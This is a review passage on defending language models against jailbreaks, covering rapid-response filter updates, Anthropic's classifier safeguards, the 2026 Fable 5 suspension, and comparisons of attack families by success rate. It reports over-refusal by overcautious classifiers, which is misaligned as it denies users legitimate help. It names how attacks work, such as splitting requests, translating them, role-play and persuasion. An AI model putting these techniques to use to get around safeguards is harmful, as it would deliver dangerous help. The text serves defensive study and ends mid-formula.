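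The detector flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds. Going by its reported precision, it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts. The researchers then updated the classifier on the flagged jailbreaks, one prompt at a time. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two prompts, though some attacks took as many as 38. Role-play and similar templates were among the quickest to learn, while prompts in Base64 or Zulu took longer.

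The test was easier than real use, which makes the two-example result less impressive. The updates included only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, so the classifier never learned from a harmless prompt flagged by mistake. The ordinary training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, and many jailbreaks are far longer, so the detector may have been reacting partly to length. Like the DecipherGuard evaluation, the test included no harmless prompts in Base64 or Zulu.

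AdaptiveGuard did worse in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on six threats from a company's customer traffic. Its detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples for four of the threats. It flagged none for the other two, both kinds of misinformation in plain language, because their wording was not unusual. Ming and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but they gave AdaptiveGuard all the examples for the four threats it had partly detected, not just the ones it had flagged.

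### Updating a filter in production

That competing system, SESG, has updated the safety filter of the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies since April 2026. It needs more examples than the methods above. When a new jailbreak technique appears, Sangfor's security staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples. Most of the remaining work is automatic.

Language models work out the technique's rewriting rules and apply them to a stock of plain requests, producing about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. SESG keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones. It then retrains the filter, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on all the examples kept from this and earlier updates. The filter returns to service only if it does well on the new threat without getting much worse on the old ones.

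Harmless examples in the same format as the attack mattered. Before any updates, Sangfor's filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the role-play update, it caught 97.7% and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. Measuring only attack success would have shown almost no change. The filter could not have learned this distinction from variants of the attack alone, and ordinary user messages probably wouldn't have helped much either.

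The table gives F1 scores (maximum 100), which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocked prompts that were harmful. For each technique, the researchers used one test set from customer traffic and another they generated with a published attack.

| Technique and test set | Before updates | AdaptiveGuard | SESG after six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, customer traffic | 72.7 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
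| Classical Chinese, published attack | 74.8 | 84.0 | 94.0 |
| Role-play, customer traffic | 84.1 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| Role-play, published attack | 82.2 | 98.9 | 97.1 |
| Mathematical symbols, customer traffic | 58.0 | 92.5 | 97.0 |
| Mathematical symbols, published attack | 71.5 | 85.3 | 92.4 |

SESG scored high on the published attacks without training on them, which suggests that it learned more than the habits of Sangfor's customers. However, these are the company's own results, and they measure how well the filter detects attacks, not how often attacks succeed.

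An update took about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, five to generate training data, three to check and select it, and six to train the filter. Two of the six updates needed an extra round of training, which brought the total to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff had previously spent 40 to 90 hours on each new threat.

Over two months, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where SESG failed twice before staff took over. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the models that generate the examples, which are weak in such languages. This qualifies the finding that the choice of generator matters little. A modest model may be good enough to rewrite an English role-play prompt, but repeated attempts won't help if the generator can't write the language. SESG also handles only single requests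 and single exchanges, so it doesn't defend against attacks that develop over several turns.

### Harm before the update

Any defence that learns from successful attacks lets some of them succeed first. A simple formula shows what determines the number:

harmful answers before the update = r × (D + U)

Here r is the number of harmful answers attackers obtain per hour, D is the number of hours before the developer notices the attack, and U is the number of hours needed to update the defence.

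Suppose attackers obtain ten harmful answers an hour and the developer notices after 48 hours. If the update then takes 65 hours, near the middle of the range for Sangfor's manual process, they obtain 1,130 answers. If it takes SESG's 16 hours, they obtain 640. The update is four times as fast, but the number of harmful answers falls by less than half because faster updating doesn't shorten the first 48 hours. SESG's 16 hours don't include the time before staff learn of a threat, and the final release review may add more time.

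Peng and colleagues reply that how much the delay matters depends on the threat. The developer has time to react if an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious damage, or tests a jailbreak on minor requests before dangerous ones. They accept that rapid response may not be enough on its own if one answer can cause great harm. They also expect earlier detection if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well, use much the same methods as malicious attackers and have a reason to report what they find.

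This reply is fair, but it is a large concession. The paper presents rapid response as an alternative to building highly robust defences, but for the most dangerous requests, rapid response can only supplement them.

Anthropic uses rapid response to supplement other defences. In May 2025, it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant mainly to stop people using its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Classifiers screen prompts and answers in real time, so rapid response is needed only when a new jailbreak gets past them. Anthropic backs up the classifiers with offline monitoring, outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and what it calls "a range of rapid response options". Huang and colleagues, whose first author is affiliated with Anthropic, write that the safeguards use the framework from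 Peng and colleagues.

To find jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic rewards people who report universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers through its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program. Anthropic patched a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and has said it may change the model's classifiers as it learns from real use.

Other systems from 2026 collect or generate new attacks without waiting for one on their own users. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at a fixed interval, such as weekly or monthly, and adds them to its stores of known attacks. It chooses datasets partly by their popularity, so an attack may have to become well known before the system adds it. *DARWIN* (2026) instead trains its filter on attacks from a generator that keeps developing new ones. This could remove the delay, but only for attacks that the generator finds before people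 do.

Huang and colleagues found that attackers can also corrupt the automatic updating process so that the updated classifier blocks harmless prompts or misses real jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each threat, partly to make this harder. That check, including preparing the examples, takes about two of the 16 hours.

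## What happens when a developer patches a jailbreak in a deployed frontier model?

Anthropic patched a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 by training a new classifier. The model already had several classifiers that looked for forbidden subject matter however the user asked for it, so the patch adjusted a large existing defence.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the original design in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that define permitted and forbidden content. In the chemical weapons example, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and common medicines.

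Anthropic turns the rules into training data as follows:

1. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests covering the categories in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software changes the form of these examples while keeping their meaning. It translates or paraphrases them, changes the system prompt or puts them into known jailbreak formats, sometimes combining several changes.
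3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including very long and multi-turn ones.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes the classifiers on all of this, together with a pool of harmless requests.

The classifiers are partly attack-specific because their training data draw on known jailbreak families, even though the rules define harm by subject. As in Sangfor's updates, the data also include harmless examples in altered forms, which should limit over-refusal. If a new jailbreak gets through, a developer can rewrite the rules to cover a missing subject or add the new format to the second or third step.

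Alongside the input classifier, an output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If its score passes a threshold, generation stops.

### Testing the first version

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (uncertainty range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 attempts they reported got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

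This was an adaptive test because the participants knew how the system worked. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which made it far too strict for normal use.

In the best reports, attackers mostly reworded the questions to sound harmless or elicited long answers that earned points from the judge, a language model with a checklist. None of the successful reports used many-shot attacks. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

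Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. They tested it on 5,681 chemical-weapons jailbreaks in formats they had left out of the training data. The attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a long-outdated model, fell from 86% to below 5%. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

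Both success rates measure the share of prompts that worked, and all the prompts were attempts at the same ten questions. A rate just below 5% would still leave about 280 working prompts. No single change of format got answers to all ten questions, but an attacker with the whole collection could have switched between formats. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, and nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version.

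### A cheaper successor

The two classifiers shared a weakness because one checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as computer code, for the model to reassemble. They could also have the model answer in metaphors or code words that meant little without the prompt.

These tricks made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one attack of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. The difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

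*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes three successive improvements. The first was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed more compute, so the researchers next added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only the suspicious part. In the final system, a probe does the first screening by applying a simple formula to the main model's internal signals. The model calculates these signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

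The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
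| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the clearest improvement. The paper also compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the first row of the table gives a fairer comparison. There, a newer implementation of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the reduction in refusals didn't come from the new architecture.

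The evidence on robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the test questions and the payments as testing went on. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

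OpenAI also filters in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first stage checks the topic, such as whether a message concerns biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. Both companies run these filters permanently rather than adding them in response to a particular jailbreak.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Claude Fable 5 went on general release, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. This happened in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data.

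Before Fable 5 launched, an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent the model single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, both plain and combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic says it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real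 time.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the new classifier. The government approved returning Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

The suspension left attackers no time to keep using the jailbreak, unlike an ordinary rapid-response update, but only because it cut off every user's access to the model.

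### What the 99% figure measures

Anthropic says that, in its own tests, the new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Its post omits how many prompts it tried, how much they varied and how often the previous classifiers had blocked the technique, so readers can't calculate how far the patch cut the attack success rate. Press reports, including Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), quoted the figure without independently confirming it.

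Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a general opinion, reported by the company whose safeguards were tested, and it doesn't verify the 99% figure.

The figure also counts blocked requests rather than harmful answers. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If so, the true attack success rate could be well below 1% for a single attempt, though repeated attempts could raise it.

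A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The person asking might therefore get much the same help from the older model, unless its safeguards blocked the request too. The patch makes more sense as a way to stop people from using the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

The post also does not report any test on held-out variants. It describes the classifier as targeting the behaviour in the report, which suggests it responds to the task, such as searching code for flaws, more than to Amazon's exact wording. Such a classifier should catch reworded versions of the attack, but it would also be more likely to mistake ordinary programming for an attack. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it did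 not say by how much.

The patch added false alarms to a system that already had many. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the launch version. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model.

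Outsiders often know even less than this about a patch. In 2023, for example, Robey and colleagues could only infer from falling success rates that OpenAI had probably taken some measure against suffix attacks on GPT-4.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's post doesn't explain the government's reasoning beyond saying that the directive followed the Amazon report, but the security concern is easy to understand. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Within three days of the launch, the government knew that someone had bypassed the safeguards and obtained exploit code, and it could not yet have known what else the technique could make the model do.

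Anthropic responded that the technique exposed nothing dangerous. When it tested other models on the same vulnerabilities, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also explains why a bypass can be harmless. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, and calls these requests a safety margin. A jailbreak may get an answer to a request in the margin but still fail on anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it classes all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor bypasses of this kind.

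The comparison with other models is strong evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what they could have obtained by using the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the post doesn't describe a search for the most dangerous task the technique could unlock. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a narrow reading of the report.

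Later testing gives Anthropic's view some support. In July, FAR.AI independently searched for a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 and found none, though this was after the patch. Claims of a new jailbreak on the day of the model's return remain unconfirmed.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and it expects people to find many minor ones and some that are narrow but harmful. If so, a government that forced a model offline after every jailbreak would soon have no advanced models left to use. Leaving a model online requires a quick way to tell whether a new jailbreak is minor, and in June there was no agreed method.

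### Finding and ranking the next jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. An early draft from Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four questions:

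- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The total determines the jailbreak's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

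The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so it would rate CJS-0.

By the same logic, the Amazon bypass would probably rate at or near the bottom of the scale, since weaker models could do everything it achieved. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure added danger. It also means that the company whose product the government had restricted drafted a scale that gives little weight to the reason for the restriction. The draft addresses some of the government's worry by letting reviewers raise, but not lower, the calculated rating, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals one very serious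 new flaw or when no quick fix exists.

The score also depends on how thoroughly someone has explored the jailbreak. A researcher who stops after a few easy examples may report a jailbreak that looks minor but that a more persistent attacker could develop further.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. To hear about them sooner, it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it opened a programme on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

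Outside reports reveal only the jailbreaks that people choose to disclose. To find others, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. The stored data can help Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests, each of which looks harmless to a classifier, and identify false alarms. Anthropic says it won't train new Claude models on the data, logs all human access to it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

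Thirty-day retention is a problem for businesses that don't let suppliers keep their data. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the data stay in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, the customer does any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, which presumably makes jailbreaks in their traffic harder to investigate.

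### Did the false alarms come down?

Over the following months, Anthropic reported large reductions in blocked requests, starting with biology. At launch, Fable 5 had passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms or schoolwork benefited most, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5.

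The June patch had done its damage in coding, and changes there came with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* makes two different claims, that the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Some requests therefore stopped triggering the classifiers because the company had decided to allow them, not because the classifiers had become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

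The new policy allows most of what the Amazon bypass had achieved. In June, users needed a jailbreak to make Fable 5 list vulnerabilities in software. By September, they could generally just ask, although requests to write exploits or to search compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model. This fits Anthropic's claim that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. The change also makes the 99% figure less relevant to later versions, since blocking that behaviour was no longer the aim.

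Another reduction followed in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the September and November reductions in cybersecurity applied to the same traffic, about 16% of the earlier interventions would remain. This is only a rough estimate because the September figure was for Claude Code sessions, while the November figure covered several products.

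All these numbers come from Anthropic, and a fall in blocked requests could also mean that the classifiers became easier to get past. For Fable 5.1, the company commissioned tests from two outside organisations, along with automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

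According to Anthropic's November product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, much of the June arrangement was still in place. Flagged cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8 in most Claude applications, and 30-day retention remained the default. Security professionals and biologists whose work triggers the classifiers can apply to verification programmes for looser safeguards. These programmes check who is asking because a classifier can't reliably tell a hired security tester from a criminal when both send the same request.

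## Do these defences hold against formats they were not built for?

A defence built against one jailbreak family can face variants of the same attack, attacks from other families, or an attacker who adapts to the defence. Defences usually do best against the variants. For example, the fine-tuned classifier in Peng and colleagues' rapid-response study kept most of its effect on held-out variants.

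Results on other families are less consistent. Zeng and colleagues' persuasion defences also weakened PAIR, but R2D2, a model trained against gibberish suffixes, answered almost every past-tense request. These results come from separate studies with different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so they don't establish which defences work best against attacks they weren't built for. Answering that question requires a study that runs many attacks against many defences under the same rules.

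### Many attacks under one set of rules

Chu and colleagues ran such a comparison in their study of 17 attacks, later published as *JailbreakRadar*. They tested 16 of the attacks against eight defences, first separately and then combined. The defences included the self-reminder, a perplexity filter, three generations of Llama Guard, and Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta for detecting jailbreaks.

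The table gives attack success rates for four of the attacks, averaged over up to eight models. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, all now out of date.

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-mode persona | 41% | 37% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Mutated public jailbreaks | 55% | 49% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 28% | 23% | 4% | 27% | 3% |
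| PAIR | 61% | 53% | 60% | 53% | 17% |

Prompt-Guard almost eliminated the first two attacks but barely affected the Zulu one, while the perplexity filter did the opposite. Chu and colleagues attribute Prompt-Guard's results to where the attacks come from. The persona prompt is a public jailbreak, and the mutated prompts start from public jailbreaks, so they share features that a classifier can recognise. PAIR writes a new prompt for each request and doesn't need a known jailbreak to start from.

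The self-reminder lowered these four rates by only four to eight percentage points, far less than the fall from 67% to 19% that Xie and colleagues measured on ChatGPT. For the persona attack, part of the difference may be because the average includes several models on which that attack already failed.

With all eight defences running, seven of the 16 attacks never succeeded, but none of the defences stopped every attack. The most successful remaining attack was DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces that look harmless separately. Its success rate fell from 62% to 34%. Some of that 34% was probably legitimate help with the acceptable requests on the list.

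### The same defence on two models

*SelfDefend* describes a defence meant to work against every jailbreak family. A second copy of the model reads the user's prompt while the main model prepares its answer. In one version, the second copy points out any harmful part of the prompt, and in the other, it summarises what the user really wants and judges whether that is harmful. The system releases the answer only if the second copy finds nothing harmful.

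The table gives results for the version that worked better on each model, which was the summary of intent on GPT-3.5 and the direct question on GPT-4. Each cell shows the attack success rate without the defence, then with it.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 25.6% → 0.7% | 4.7% → 0.2% |
| GCG suffixes | 56% → 19% | 8% → 0% |
| PAIR | 72% → 29% | 33% → 10% |
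| DrAttack | 78% → 71% | 74% → 4% |
| Requests in Bengali | 39.3% → 20.3% | 7.6% → 1.2% |

On GPT-3.5, the relative reduction ranged from 9% for DrAttack to 97% for the jailbreaks collected online. On GPT-4, it was at least about 70% for all ten attacks. The difference on DrAttack suggests that the range of formats the defence works against depends heavily on how well the checking model interprets disguised requests. When used alone as the checker, GPT-3.5 missed 86% of the DrAttack prompts, and GPT-4 missed 5%.

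For most of the attacks, the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which probably inflates the rates.

The question put to the checker also matters. To avoid the cost of GPT-4, the researchers trained two small Llama 2 models to imitate its judgements on requests from an Anthropic collection. One learned to point out harmful text, and the other learned to state the user's intention. On GPT-3.5, DrAttack succeeded 62% of the time with the harmful-text model as the defence and 16% with the intention model. Puzzler, which hints at the request through a series of clues, succeeded 7% of the time with the harmful-text model and 20% with the intention model. Both models were trained on the same requests, so the difference came from what each had learned to look for.

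Using both checkers together matched the better one on each of these attacks, at 16% and 7%. It also lowered the success rate of the Bengali requests to 18.7%, although all the training examples were in English. The share of ordinary requests that GPT-3.5 answered fell from 97.7% to 94.7%.

Perplexity filters have had mixed results against translated attacks. The filter in *SelfDefend* stopped 97% of the suffix attacks prepared for GPT-3.5 but let through every prompt from the other nine attacks, including the Bengali ones. The filter in Chu and colleagues' study stopped most of the otherwise successful Zulu attacks. Differences in the languages, the thresholds and the models used to calculate perplexity may all have contributed to the different results, so a developer can't assume that a filter that catches one translated attack will catch another.

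### Why an average can hide a gap

Like added defences, models' own safeguards cover some attack formats better than others. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this by using AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, then running them all on ten models. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and GPT-4o was the judge.

The agents' versions were fairly faithful. Their success rates were higher or lower than the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and by at most 20. In the comparison of models, each attack kept its usual settings, so some attacks had more attempts than others.

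Two of the models came from OpenAI in 2025 and are no longer its strongest. On GPT-5.1, the average attack success rate was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, the average was 9.13%, and half of the attacks never worked. But Mousetrap, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it in steps, succeeded 82% of the time, and an attack that presents the request as work on a crime report succeeded 51.1% of the time. Together, these two attacks account for almost half of that average.

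An average is the success rate of an attack chosen at random, but attackers choose deliberately. Someone who knew which of the 30 attacks worked best would succeed at least 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B and 94% on GPT-5.1.

This also makes an average a poor way to judge an attack-specific defence. The two highest attack success rates against GPT-5.1, 94% and 90%, came from two versions of the same attack. A perfect defence against both would lower the average only from 29.5% to 23.4%, even though it would stop the most successful known attack. An attacker could still switch to another attack that works 78% of the time. To see both effects, a developer needs the result for each attack as well as the average.

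The gaps also differed between models. The attack that succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. Requests written as code, database queries or other structured text averaged a 65.2% success rate on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that a commercial assistant has to handle structured text reliably, while a model intended for research can be more restrictive with it. That is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't establish it.

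Developers may also have trained their models on older attacks. Two attacks from 2023, including TAP (a more elaborate version of PAIR), never worked on GPT-5.1, while the model's two worst results came from an attack published in October 2025. But age doesn't fully explain the results, since an attack from 2024 still worked 78% of the time and one from June 2025 failed completely.

### Uneven protection on Claude models

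A 2026 red-team study of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 found smaller gaps of the same kind. The researchers used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, economic crime, harassment and child safety. They chose four kinds of attack:

- Fixed text transformations encode a request, split it up or put it into a template, without reacting to the model's answer.
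- One-shot persuasion rewrites the request once in a persuasive form, using the method from Zeng and colleagues' study.
- PAIR revises the request in response to the model's answers.
- TAP does the same but explores several possible revisions at each step.

The researchers didn't run the text transformations or PAIR on Fable 5.1, and their PAIR tests on the other two models were incomplete. A fair comparison of all three models therefore covers only persuasion and TAP.

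One model flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five models then reviewed them. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of the five agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text transformations | 0.2% or less | 0.2% or less | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The text transformations almost always failed. In about 50,000 attempts on each model, the panel confirmed 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 (0.2% of attempts) and 17 from Fable 5. Even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 involved different requests, they would cover only about 1% of the requests on the list. In 2023, Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4, so these results suggest that safety training has since largely fixed this weakness.

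Persuasion attacks still sometimes succeeded. The rates in the table are far lower than the 92% that Zeng and colleagues reported on GPT-4, but they allowed up to 400 prompts per request and this study allowed one. The study doesn't show how high the rates would rise with more attempts.

The persuasion rate was 18 times as high on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, the model it replaced. Some of the increase may be due to the researchers using a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. They consider the exact size of the change unreliable but its direction reliable, because TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacking model alone wouldn't explain. The result suggests that protection against a known family can weaken when a developer updates a model.

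### Refusals, judges and subjects

Fable 5's advantage over the other two models partly reflects how often it returned nothing. It gave a non-empty response to 56.1% of the persuasion and TAP prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that received a response, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion's success rates still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively.

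An empty response is still a failure for the attacker, however. The rates over all prompts describe the protection users encountered in the test, while the rates over answered prompts are more useful for guessing what might happen if the developer made the model less reluctant to respond.

The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges' votes are required. If two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have had a slightly higher combined rate for persuasion and TAP than Fable 5.1, at 9.91% compared with 9.75%. Under the four-vote rule, Opus 4.8 had the lower rate, at 5.76% compared with 8.19%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold.

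Individual judges confirmed between 20.0% and 66.5% of the flagged answers. They reviewed only these answers, not any that the initial scoring model had missed, so the true rates may be higher. Nobody has checked the results by hand on a large scale.

Since the paper's first round of tests, the researchers have added Fable 5.1 and replaced an earlier panel of three judges. One of those judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged answers and so had almost decided the vote alone. Some numbers in the paper still don't match. One passage counts 477 TAP successes on Fable 5, while the main results imply 393. The larger number may be left over from the earlier judging.

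The results also varied by subject. Across persuasion and TAP, cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8 but only 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion succeeded much more often on Fable 5.1 for economic crime (15.7%) and for harassment and similar requests (11.3%), possibly because Anthropic built the Fable models' classifiers to cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but not fraud or harassment. If so, the classifiers hold across formats because they respond to the subject of a request. But the study didn't test them separately, and its authors say they did not model production safeguards such as output filters.

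### Attackers who adapt

PAIR and TAP adjust their prompts to a model's answers, but they follow a fixed procedure designed before any of these defences or models existed. A determined attacker can also change the procedure. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported bypassing 12 defences with adapted attacks, which had success rates above 90% against most of them.

That result should lower confidence in many of the best figures for attack-specific defences, including the tuned summariser's 2% against persuasion and SafeEnd's 4.2% against many-shot attacks. Neither figure was measured against an attacker who adapted to the defence. These defences would not necessarily each fail 90% of the time, because Nasr and colleagues' results apply only to the 12 they tested.

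Defence papers that include adaptive attacks often try only one or two, as Xie and colleagues did with the self-reminder and Robey and colleagues did with SmoothLLM. Researchers want their defence to work, so they have less reason than an attacker to keep looking for a way past it. Paying outsiders for successful attacks, as Anthropic did with its constitutional classifiers, reduces this problem.

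A defence that fails under adaptive attack can still be useful. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but says that finding them has taken increasing effort. It made only partial progress against Fable 5 before launch, which is consistent with that trend.

How much the extra effort helps depends on how long a jailbreak remains usable. Ignoring the cost of individual prompts, the attacker's effort per harmful answer is:

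effort per answer = F / N

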